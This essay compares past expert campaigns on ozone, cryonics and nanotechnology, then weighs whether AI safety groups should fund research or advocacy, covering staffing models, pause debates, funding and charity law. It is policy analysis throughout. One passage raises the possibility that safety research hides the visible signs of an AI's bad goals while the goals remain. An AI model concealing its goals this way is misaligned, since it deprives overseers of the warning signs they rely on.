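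Wider limits took much longer. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. In September 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. They later tightened it into a phase-out.

The discovery of the ozone hole probably sped up the Montreal Protocol, but it can't fully explain it. Governments had already signed the Vienna Convention, a general agreement to protect the ozone layer, in March 1985, two months before the discovery appeared in print. They also signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. DuPont accepted the idea of international limits in 1986, and it could expect to sell the chemicals that replaced CFCs.

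Rowland was also lucky, in a grim way, that the damage became obvious so soon. He and Molina had predicted a slow loss of ozone over many decades, which for years would have been hard to distinguish from natural variation. The hole appeared early because ice clouds over Antarctica speed up the destruction, an effect nobody had predicted. Without those clouds, he might have been dismissed as an alarmist for another decade, even though he was right about the chemistry.

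### Cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after medicine can no longer sustain them, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Its advocates wanted scientists and doctors to take it seriously and the public to sign up, and they went to the public first. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, set out the idea in a popular book in 1964, and the first preservation followed in 1967.

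Luke Muehlhauser examined cryonics in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). Its advocates got plenty of media attention before they had done much technical work, and they were often dismissive of cryobiologists, the scientists who study how cold affects living tissue. The cryobiologists resented the attention, and some wrongly assumed that it had brought in a lot of money. By one account, the cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds, barred them from professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. By 2017 companies had preserved only about 250 people.

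That account comes from a cryonicist, who may be biased. The cryobiologists also had reasons other than jealousy. Nobody had revived a preserved person, and in 1979 it emerged that nine bodies in a vault near Los Angeles had thawed when the money for their care ran out. The cryobiologists would have wanted to avoid being associated with that even if cryonicists had never spoken to a journalist.

### Molecular nanotechnology

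Eric Drexler, an engineer, proposed building machines small enough to assemble products atom by atom. He wanted research into these "assemblers" and preparation for their dangers, including the risk that some might copy themselves out of control. He published a technical paper in 1981, but he became famous through a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), and did not publish a full technical treatment until 1992. Because of the 1981 paper, Muehlhauser's charge that the field sought publicity before doing much science is slightly unfair to Drexler, though it is fair to the movement as a whole.

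By the late 1990s the word "nanotechnology" appealed to governments, and chemists and materials scientists were using it for their own work on very small structures. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, urged Congress to fund that kind of research. President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000.

Smalley then attacked Drexler's idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that an assembler would need several tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction, but that the fingers wouldn't fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells contain molecular machines that build other molecules precisely. In a further exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that these machines work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon. He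 also accused Drexler and his associates of frightening children.

Neither had an experiment that could settle the matter. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such machines might eventually do. President Bush had already signed a law in December 2003 that authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, but most of the funding went to chemistry and materials science rather than these machines. Drexler had little part in it. His campaign had helped to make the word "nanotechnology" popular, but other people used the word without adopting his idea.

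Muehlhauser thinks publicity and disparagement may have slowed both fields, but he is very uncertain, because the fields' doubtful feasibility might fully explain their slow progress. Nadrian Seeman, a chemist who began trying to build structures from DNA at about the time Drexler began his own work, is a rough comparison. He worked with little publicity for about twenty years, and by the early 2000s many other groups were joining him. But he also kept producing structures that worked, so it is unclear how much of his success came from staying quiet and how much from having results.

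### Three lessons people might draw

The table lists each case's requests separately because some communities won one and lost another. A "substitute" is something people could use or do instead of what the experts wanted them to give up.

| Request | First audience | Experts in the field | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian control of atomic energy | Colleagues, then Congress | Mostly in favour | The McMahon bill | Won in 1946 |
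| International control of the bomb | Heads of government | Mostly in favour | None that both powers accepted | Failed |
| Pause and rules for recombinant DNA | Other biologists | Mostly in favour | Safer procedures | Won by 1976 |
| No CFCs in spray cans | Scientists, then the press | Divided | Pumps and other propellants | Won in 1978 |
| Worldwide limits on CFCs | Scientists, then the press | Divided at first | Few at first | Partly won in 1987 |
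| Acceptance of cryonics | The public | Mostly opposed | Does not apply | Failed |
| Research on assemblers | The public | Mostly opposed or indifferent | Does not apply | Mostly failed |

These cases give mixed support to the idea that campaigners should win over their peers first. Asilomar and the two failures at the bottom of the table fit it well. But most atomic scientists favoured international control and it still failed, while Rowland helped to get spray cans changed when many chemists would not invite him to speak. The National Academy's support may have mattered more to officials than his popularity did. If so, it would make sense for a safety group to have an independent body check its findings before worrying about whether colleagues approve of its campaign.

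Weak evidence could also explain both the early publicity and the eventual failures, because people with weak evidence are less likely to convince their peers and more likely to appeal to the public instead. The same confounding makes shared papers look better than unshared ones.

A second lesson is to ask for something specific, though that isn't always enough. The biologists named two kinds of experiment, and CFCs in spray cans were an easy target to describe. But the Baruch Plan failed even though it specified the stages in which the United States would disarm. A specific request may help officials to act when they are already inclined to grant it. Specific requests also tend to involve easier problems, since people can ask for a precise remedy only when they know roughly what would work.

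The third lesson, to have a usable substitute, has the best evidence. The same chemists used the same theory against CFCs in spray cans and in refrigerators, and won on spray cans nine years before they won on refrigerators. Companies could replace an aerosol with a pump or another gas fairly cheaply, but had no equally easy replacement for the coolant in a refrigerator. However, people valued refrigerators more than spray cans, so they would have given up spray cans first even if the substitutes had been equally good.

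Regulation can also lead companies to develop substitutes. Chemical companies had little reason to spend money replacing CFCs until they expected governments to limit their use, so a campaign that waits for a perfect substitute could wait too long. This history gives more support to the group with a better safety test than to a campaign to halt the most advanced AI, which can't offer companies anything to sell in the meantime.

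### Why these cases can't establish the lessons

Seven outcomes are too few to distinguish between the many possible explanations. Grace lists eleven factors that participants or observers thought important at Asilomar alone, from the size of the field to a popular film about a deadly microbe. If none of the eleven mattered, and a coin toss decided whether each was present for each request in the table, there would still be about an even chance that at least one would match six or more of the seven results. The requests are also not independent, since two come from the same atomic scientists and two from the same ozone chemists.

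Some campaigns are also remembered much better than others. Experts who wrote to Congress, got no reply and went back to work would have left little for historians to find. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled AI safety and partly because good sources existed. Cases chosen this way can suggest ideas, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a strategy works. A better study would list every public warning by scientists in a given period, including those that turned out to be wrong, before checking which ones succeeded.

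A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Asilomar shows that scientists can voluntarily pause promising research, and Rowland's career shows that a scientist who campaigns can recover professionally. But one case of each isn't enough to estimate how likely these outcomes are.

Applying the cases to AI adds further uncertainty. Zaidi and Dafoe call the nuclear story a single observation and list many ways it differs from AI. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build most AI and already earn large sums from it. Inspectors can detect a nuclear test more easily than a training run. The atomic scientists were arguing about a weapon that had destroyed two cities, so they did not have to convince anyone that it worked.

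## Whether safety research groups should spend resources on advocacy

The historical evidence does little to settle whether a research group that can fund one more salary should spend it on research or advocacy. People in the AI safety community have argued about this for years. Most want some of both, and they disagree mainly about where the next person or dollar should go and who should do the campaigning.

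### A model of the next hire

Let R be the value a group's research would have if everyone who ought to use it did, and let a be the chance that they use it. The expected benefit is

B = R × a

For small changes, the percentage change in B is roughly the percentage change in R plus the percentage change in a. So a new researcher is the better hire if they would raise R by a larger percentage than a new advocate would raise a.

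Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 0.200, that one more researcher would add 1% to R, and that one more advocate would raise a to 0.204. Campaigning may also reduce the group's credibility, which would lower a.

| Hire | Loss of credibility | Chance of use | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | None | 0.200 | +1.0% |
| Advocate | None | 0.204 | +2.0% |
| Advocate | 0.002 | 0.202 | +1.0% |
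| Advocate | 0.003 | 0.201 | +0.5% |
| Advocate | 0.005 | 0.199 | −0.5% |

A loss of 0.003 is enough to make the researcher the better choice. No experiment on scientists' credibility could detect an effect that small, so a group can't look up the answer.

The model also assumes that advocacy is useful only for getting research used. A campaign to slow AI development could be valuable even if nobody published another paper. To include this, we can add a second term:

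B = R × a + s × V

Here V is the value of a slowdown and s is the chance of getting one. Let R be 100, so the group's research is worth 20. The researcher adds 0.2, and the advocate adds 0.1 after the credibility loss of 0.003. If a slowdown is worth 2,000 and the advocate raises its chance by one in ten thousand, the advocate adds another 0.2, for a total of 0.3, and is again the better hire. If the campaign provokes opponents and lowers the chance by the same amount, hiring the advocate does net harm.

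Most of the positions below amount to different guesses about these quantities. Someone who thinks a pause would be harmful gives V a negative value. V also depends partly on research, because extra time is worth more if somebody uses it to make AI safer. Carlsmith (2026) makes a similar division in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he treats safety as dependent on progress in safety research, the ability to judge the size of the risk, and the ability to restrain AI development.

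### The case for more advocacy

*Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* is a 2023 conversation between Elmore, who was then organising protests for an AI pause, and Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Elmore doubts that information is enough, because people often don't know how to interpret it or what to do about it. She thinks people who see a protest understand at once that somebody finds something unacceptable. She also thinks people expect anyone who knows of a danger to the whole world to be out on the streets, and she was herself puzzled that AI safety researchers were not.

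Elmore's slogan, "Pause AI", leaves out how long the pause should last and how it would work. She thinks that is fine because listeners take away the more general message that AI is dangerous and that there is a remedy that doesn't involve building it. Above all, she wants developers to have to show that AI is safe, instead of critics having to show that it is dangerous, as they do now.

robo (2024), in *robo's Shortform*, accuses the whole field of a mistake. From 2013 to 2023, in robo's view, it answered the question of how to stop people from building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI, and looked down on ordinary methods such as asking governments for a ban. robo also warned that nobody was planning for the day when 40% of people shared the field's fears. That is partly an argument for a different kind of research, since a legislature that suddenly wants to act needs a bill that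 somebody has already drafted.

The polls suggest that most of the public already wants more caution but doesn't yet care very much. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that if people cared more, they could have more influence than the AI companies, because politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about.

Katja Grace, who wrote the Asilomar case study, rejects several reasons for caution. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little. She thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget about something so useful. She also doubts that the public is too unpredictable to involve.

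Her first argument is strong for anyone who accepts the 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment that the median AI researcher gave in 2023, but much weaker for someone who thinks the chance is one in a million. It also depends on regulation reducing the danger, and a badly designed rule could cost a lot without making AI safer.

In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that the opportunity to slow AI down will probably be short, and that groups that organise ordinary people have received far too little money compared with the rest of the field and need more within weeks. Gates used to run such a group, and most of the organisations in the post wrote their own descriptions, so the post is less reliable on what they would achieve with the money than on which of them want it.

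The 2025 essay *Safety researchers should take a public stance* argues that researchers inside AI companies should say so publicly if they privately prefer a ban on building dangerous AI to the current race. Doing so takes almost no research time, so the staffing model provides little reason against it, though speaking out may have other downsides for the researchers.

### Three researchers for every advocate

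The most detailed argument for moving staff from research to advocacy appeared in a seven-post series on AI governance in 2025. The writer, who ran a campaign group in Washington, used websites and LinkedIn to count everyone in the United States who worked on AI policy and favoured some regulation. The count came to the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

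The author thinks this is backwards, and compares it with a building site that has more surveyors than carpenters. One surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but a lone carpenter gains little from a fifth surveyor. The author then ranks work by its distance from the goal of changing AI companies' incentives:

- Legislators and regulators change the incentives directly.
- Advocates, one step away, persuade legislators and regulators.
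- Drafters, two steps away, write the bills that advocates promote.
- Critics of particular proposals are three steps away.
- Researchers who classify risks or make general forecasts are at least four steps away.

If any link is missing, the work before it has no effect. The author describes meeting with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, and with a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works. Filling these gaps in knowledge takes conversations rather than new papers.

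The count is rough. The author classified people by job title, made quick judgements about who worked on AI policy, and did not publish the list. The author left out the ten staff of their own group because donors had mostly declined to fund it and the staff were likely to leave. Including them lowers the ratio to 3.1. The count also omits the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Including them but not the author's group raises the ratio to 4.0. Some researchers also talk to officials. If all researchers spent a tenth of their time on this and were half as effective as professional advocates, the ratio would still be about 2.8.

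A larger problem is that the count omits technical safety researchers. It compares policy researchers with policy advocates, so a group that builds safety tests can't use it to decide how many advocates to hire. It also predates the election spending, video campaigns and advertising of 2026. Even a newer count of people would leave out much of that activity, because a super PAC can spend millions of dollars with a small staff.

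The comparison to carpenters and surveyors also doesn't quite fit the model above, because in a product such as R × a, better research makes each advocate more valuable and more advocates make research more valuable. The ratio does show how large each additional hire is relative to existing staff. One more researcher adds 0.5% to the research staff, while one more advocate adds 1.8% to the advocacy staff. If research and advocacy responded equally to a given percentage increase in staff, the advocate would do 3.6 times as much good. The existing ratio would be right only if research responded 3.6 times as strongly as advocacy to the same percentage increase.

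That seems unlikely for papers that classify risks in general terms. It is more plausible for a field with an unsolved technical problem, because researchers must invent a safety test before anyone can promote it.

Good research also helps ideas reach policymakers. A reader of the series pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that the American vice president read. Its authors had spent most of their effort on the research behind it, which helped make it credible. The series' author replied that the scenario itself worked as advocacy, with the research on a secondary page for readers who wanted it. Another reader suggested that, now that the research was done, the scenario's authors should spend more of their time meeting policymakers. All three could be right, because they describe different stages of the same project.

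### The case for concentrating on research

During a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described two futures for the AI safety community. In the first, the community knows more about cutting-edge AI than any other group. Talented young researchers join because the discussions are interesting, and when the public demands regulation, there are plenty of competent people to staff the new institutions. In the second, the community comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away experts, exaggerates the danger of current models and opposes some of the most useful safety research, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The regulations it wins are full of loopholes because its members put making a statement first.

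Ngo admitted that he was exaggerating. He wanted campaigners to think about what they were doing to the culture of the field, not to stop campaigning.

A reader replied that both stories could just as easily end the opposite way. The researchers in the first future might make steady progress that comes too late, or speed up the race by attracting talent to AI. The campaigners in the second might build a broad coalition, pass laws and direct hundreds of billions of dollars to useful technology, as environmentalists did for clean energy. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done this well, but he thought money would help AI safety research less, because progress there is harder to measure and funding is less of a bottleneck.

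The exchange shows that a vivid scenario proves little. But someone could test Ngo's fear about experts by asking machine-learning researchers who considered safety work and turned it down whether the campaigns put them off.

By the middle of his conversation with Elmore, Miles was convinced that a pause would be better than no pause, but not that campaigning for one would make the world better. He can break a technical problem into pieces and check his understanding of each, but he thinks there are few chances to test theories in politics, and that political actions often have the opposite of their intended effect. He found it almost dishonest to advocate loudly for a policy he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse.

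A policy with a 20% chance of doing harm is still well worth supporting if it has an 80% chance of doing an equal amount of good. Miles's point is a bigger problem for advocacy than for the policy, because a campaign for a good policy can still fail or backfire.

He also thinks people give activists too much credit compared with inventors. Reliable birth control may have done more for women than campaigns for their rights, and cheap clean energy may do more for the climate than protests. In an exchange from November 2026, cousin_it, a LessWrong user, gave the counterexample of Ralph Nader, who never worked on car technology but helped make cars safer. These examples are compatible, because engineers had already invented the seat belt when Nader's campaign helped bring about the federal rules that put one in every new American car. Advocacy should therefore help most when a remedy exists but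 companies aren't using it, and research should help most when there is no remedy yet.

### Whether safety staff should stop and speak out

In the autumn of 2026, the debate turned to people inside the AI companies. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticised the view that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). Supporters of SURA hold that companies that take safety seriously should stop even if their rivals don't, and that their employees, including those who work on safety, should quit.

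Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he doubts that it will happen, and wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Under Plan C, the careful companies stay ahead for as long as they can. When their models are on the brink of superintelligence, they pause together to work on safety, then release their AI just before less careful rivals catch up. A six-month lead would give them six months of research with the most advanced models. They would lose that lead if they stopped now, and would have nobody to use it if their safety researchers resigned.

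Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that much of the chance of survival may lie in worlds where Plan A fails. But he expects that reasonable calls to stop will help both plans, and he thinks resignations that raise the alarm obviously work. Jacob Coxon's resignation did get attention, but he worked on making models more capable, so safety research lost nothing when he left. The thousandth such resignation would also presumably get much less attention than the first.

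Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the proposal for a unilateral pause. A company could stop research on making its models more capable, move those staff to safety and products, and resume if no other company followed. This would use up some but not all of its lead. Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

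Seth Herd and cousin_it debated the question in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026). They revised their statements in private until both were willing to stop, and reported that they had convinced each other on many points. Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026) summarizes the main positions, but it was written by an AI model and should be treated with some care. One position is that activism is undervalued because AI companies move faster than society, so some money should shift towards it. The other is that the answer depends on the project, and it comes with a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own estimates.

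Barlark also reports a suggestion that fewer than 5% of the companies' safety researchers (fewer than ten in a company with 200) should quit publicly, along with a larger share of the people who make models more capable. If every worried researcher left, only optimists would remain to judge whether a model was safe.

The exchange also raises the possibility that some safety research does harm. If researchers remove the visible signs that an AI has bad goals but leave the goals, there will be fewer frightening incidents to make people cautious. In the model, such research would have a negative R, so getting companies to adopt it would make matters worse. Deliberately leaving the problems visible is also risky, because nobody knows whether the next incident will be small enough to learn from.

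Some people oppose a pause. In a 2023 essay, Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued that safety researchers need advanced models to learn from, and that a pause could push development to less careful countries or lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ended. Others put more weight on the benefits of AI. Miles himself pointed out that inventing a vaccine a year sooner can save thousands of lives, and Andrew Ng thinks fears of extinction are badly wrong. A group that opposes a pause could still campaign for incident reports or independent testing.

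### What the cost-effectiveness estimates count

A funder could try to decide by comparing results per dollar. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried this for people who make videos about AI safety. They estimated the minutes watched, adjusted them for the audience, how faithfully the video conveyed its message and how valuable they thought the message was, then divided by the cost.

Viewing time is a better measure than views, which include people who leave after three seconds. But the three adjustments to viewing time are matters of judgement, and they are multiplied together. Suppose a video costs $10,000 and 100,000 people watch it for five minutes each, which is 50 minutes per dollar. If each adjustment could reasonably be twice as high or half as high, the final figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 400 adjusted minutes per dollar.

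The unit also doesn't measure adoption. It leaves out whether viewers changed their minds, acted on what they saw, or would otherwise have watched another video on the same subject. A minute watched by a congressional aide who is drafting a bill may be worth more than a million other minutes. The estimates can help a funder choose between two similar channels, but not between a channel and a researcher, because researchers produce no viewing time.

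Estimates that go all the way to lives saved have the opposite weakness, because the stakes are so large that nearly everything looks worthwhile. The 2025 series values a life at $1 million, so a law that gives a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion casualties is worth $1 trillion. Complying with it might cost the industry $1 billion a year. On those figures, an advocate who costs $200,000 pays for themselves by raising the chance of the law by one in five million. So does a researcher who lowers the risk by a similarly tiny amount. The choice between them still depends on two small probabilities that nobody has measured.

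### Who should do the campaigning

Even if the field needs more advocacy, that doesn't mean researchers should do it. The 2025 series gives several reasons to prefer specialists. A full-time advocate can repeat the same pitch to dozens of offices and improve it each time, while a researcher who flies in twice a year can't. The best advocates also tend to enjoy meeting strangers, and few people become researchers for that reason.

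But an advocacy specialist may not know what to say when a congressional aide asks why programmers can't just write the right goals into the model. Advocates can solve this by arranging the meetings and bringing a researcher to those where technical questions are likely. If this takes a researcher ten days a year, it uses about 4% of their working time, much less than turning the research group into a campaign would.

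Individuals can also speak for themselves. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, published his essay on restraining AI with a note that he was not speaking for the company. But until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but this protection is much narrower than a right to campaign.

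American charity law restricts advocacy less than people often assume. A charity can ask legislators to support a bill, within limits. Under an optional spending test, a charity that spends $2 million a year on its work can spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, including up to $62,500 on urging the public to contact legislators. Asking a regulator to change a rule or a company to change a policy doesn't count as lobbying. Neither does a full and fair study of a bill, even if it reaches a conclusion. Charities can't support or oppose candidates at all.

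A research group can therefore usually back a single bill. A mass campaign needs a different kind of organisation, a 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Gates reports that grassroots groups lack both tax-deductible and non-deductible funding.

Access to companies is harder to protect. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research can learn most about a model if its developer lets them examine it, and the developer is free to choose an evaluator that isn't campaigning to shut the company down. Campaigning could therefore harm such a group far more than the small fall in credibility in the table. But an evaluator that keeps quiet about a danger to preserve its access isn't doing its job. A law that guaranteed access for outside evaluators would remove this conflict, so evaluators have unusually strong reasons to want one and to let others ask for it.

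A campaign can also affect groups that had no part in it. Suppose there are 50 similar research groups, and one group's campaign lowers the chance that officials use each of the other groups' findings from 0.2000 to 0.1999. Each loses 0.05% of its benefit, but together they lose more than the 2% that the campaigning group gained in the most favourable row of the table. The critics that Johnston studied attacked former employees, organisations and public figures, so it would be optimistic to assume that people judge each research group separately. A campaign can also help other groups, since an official who starts reading one group's work may go on to read another's.

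Separate campaign groups reduce this problem but don't remove it. Miles would like many groups with distinct views, including proud Luddites whom he could openly disagree with. When only one group is campaigning for a pause, he feels he has to put up with its weaker arguments. Grace is starting a group called Firebell, which would require no technical skill and would be clearly distinct from an evaluation laboratory. Its members would endorse one statement that AI is an emergency and then spread the word, whether over dinner or by ringing real bells outside AI companies (*Memo*, Grace, 2026).

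Some organisations do both research and advocacy. The Center for AI Safety's website, which includes *Field Building Projects*, lists research, support for other researchers and advocacy among the organisation's work. Combining them lets researchers and campaigners share information easily, but it also gives anyone who dislikes the campaigns a reason to distrust the papers.

Funders are in the best position to correct an imbalance, because they can fund an advocate at one organisation without taking a researcher from another. But they have conflicts of interest of their own. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of the wealth of major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz depends on AI. If so, a successful campaign to slow AI down could shrink the money available for both research and advocacy. Donors could reduce this risk by selling some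 of their AI-dependent investments or making grants sooner. A commenter on Chen's questions thought the loss might not matter, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had slowed.

### Disagreements about facts and about duty

Better evidence could narrow some of these disputes, including the one over how soon AI will become dangerous. A research project that takes three years is of little use if the danger arrives in two, unless somebody slows AI down first. But short timelines are also a problem for advocacy, because grassroots work takes time, as Gates concedes, and laws usually take longer.

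Another factual question is whether technical research can succeed. Ngo thinks that nobody knows whether making AI safe is harder than making it powerful, and that experts have often underestimated what science could do. A reader replied that the two possible errors are not equally bad, because solving safety too early does no harm. According to Barlark, if one accepts the position in the November exchange that stresses individual projects, the top priority is to find out whether today's safety results are informative about superhuman systems. If they aren't, the case for hiring another researcher to produce similar results is much weaker. How the public reacts is also a factual question, and the one that campaigners could most easily study, by randomising where they campaign.

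Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Mowshowitz thinks a person needs a very good reason to help build something that might kill everyone, and for some people no reason would be enough. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C because anyone could use its logic. Each side in a race can tell itself that it is the good one and must therefore win. He prefers the rule of acting in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

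Buterin also draws on an older essay in which Alexander calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while rhetoric works equally well for anyone. This is a reason for researchers to explain evidence rather than write slogans. But the advantage depends on the audience having time to follow the argument, which much of the public won't have.

Elmore and Miles disagree about what honesty requires in that situation. Elmore wants people to have accurate ideas, but with room for only a few words she puts the warning first, even if her listeners come away with a view of AI skewed towards its dangers. At the protest they both attended, Miles carried a sign that said "Careful Now" because he could think of little else short enough that he fully endorsed.

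They also disagree about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Elmore would leave the decision to the world's population, which she thinks is mostly cautious. Under Plan C, a few company leaders would decide. Buterin objects to a small group in one country holding so much power, though a campaign funded by a few wealthy donors raises a milder version of the same worry. Anyone who defends advocacy on democratic grounds also has to accept that a well-informed public might choose faster AI development, whereas someone who campaigns purely to prevent extinction would keep campaigning even then.
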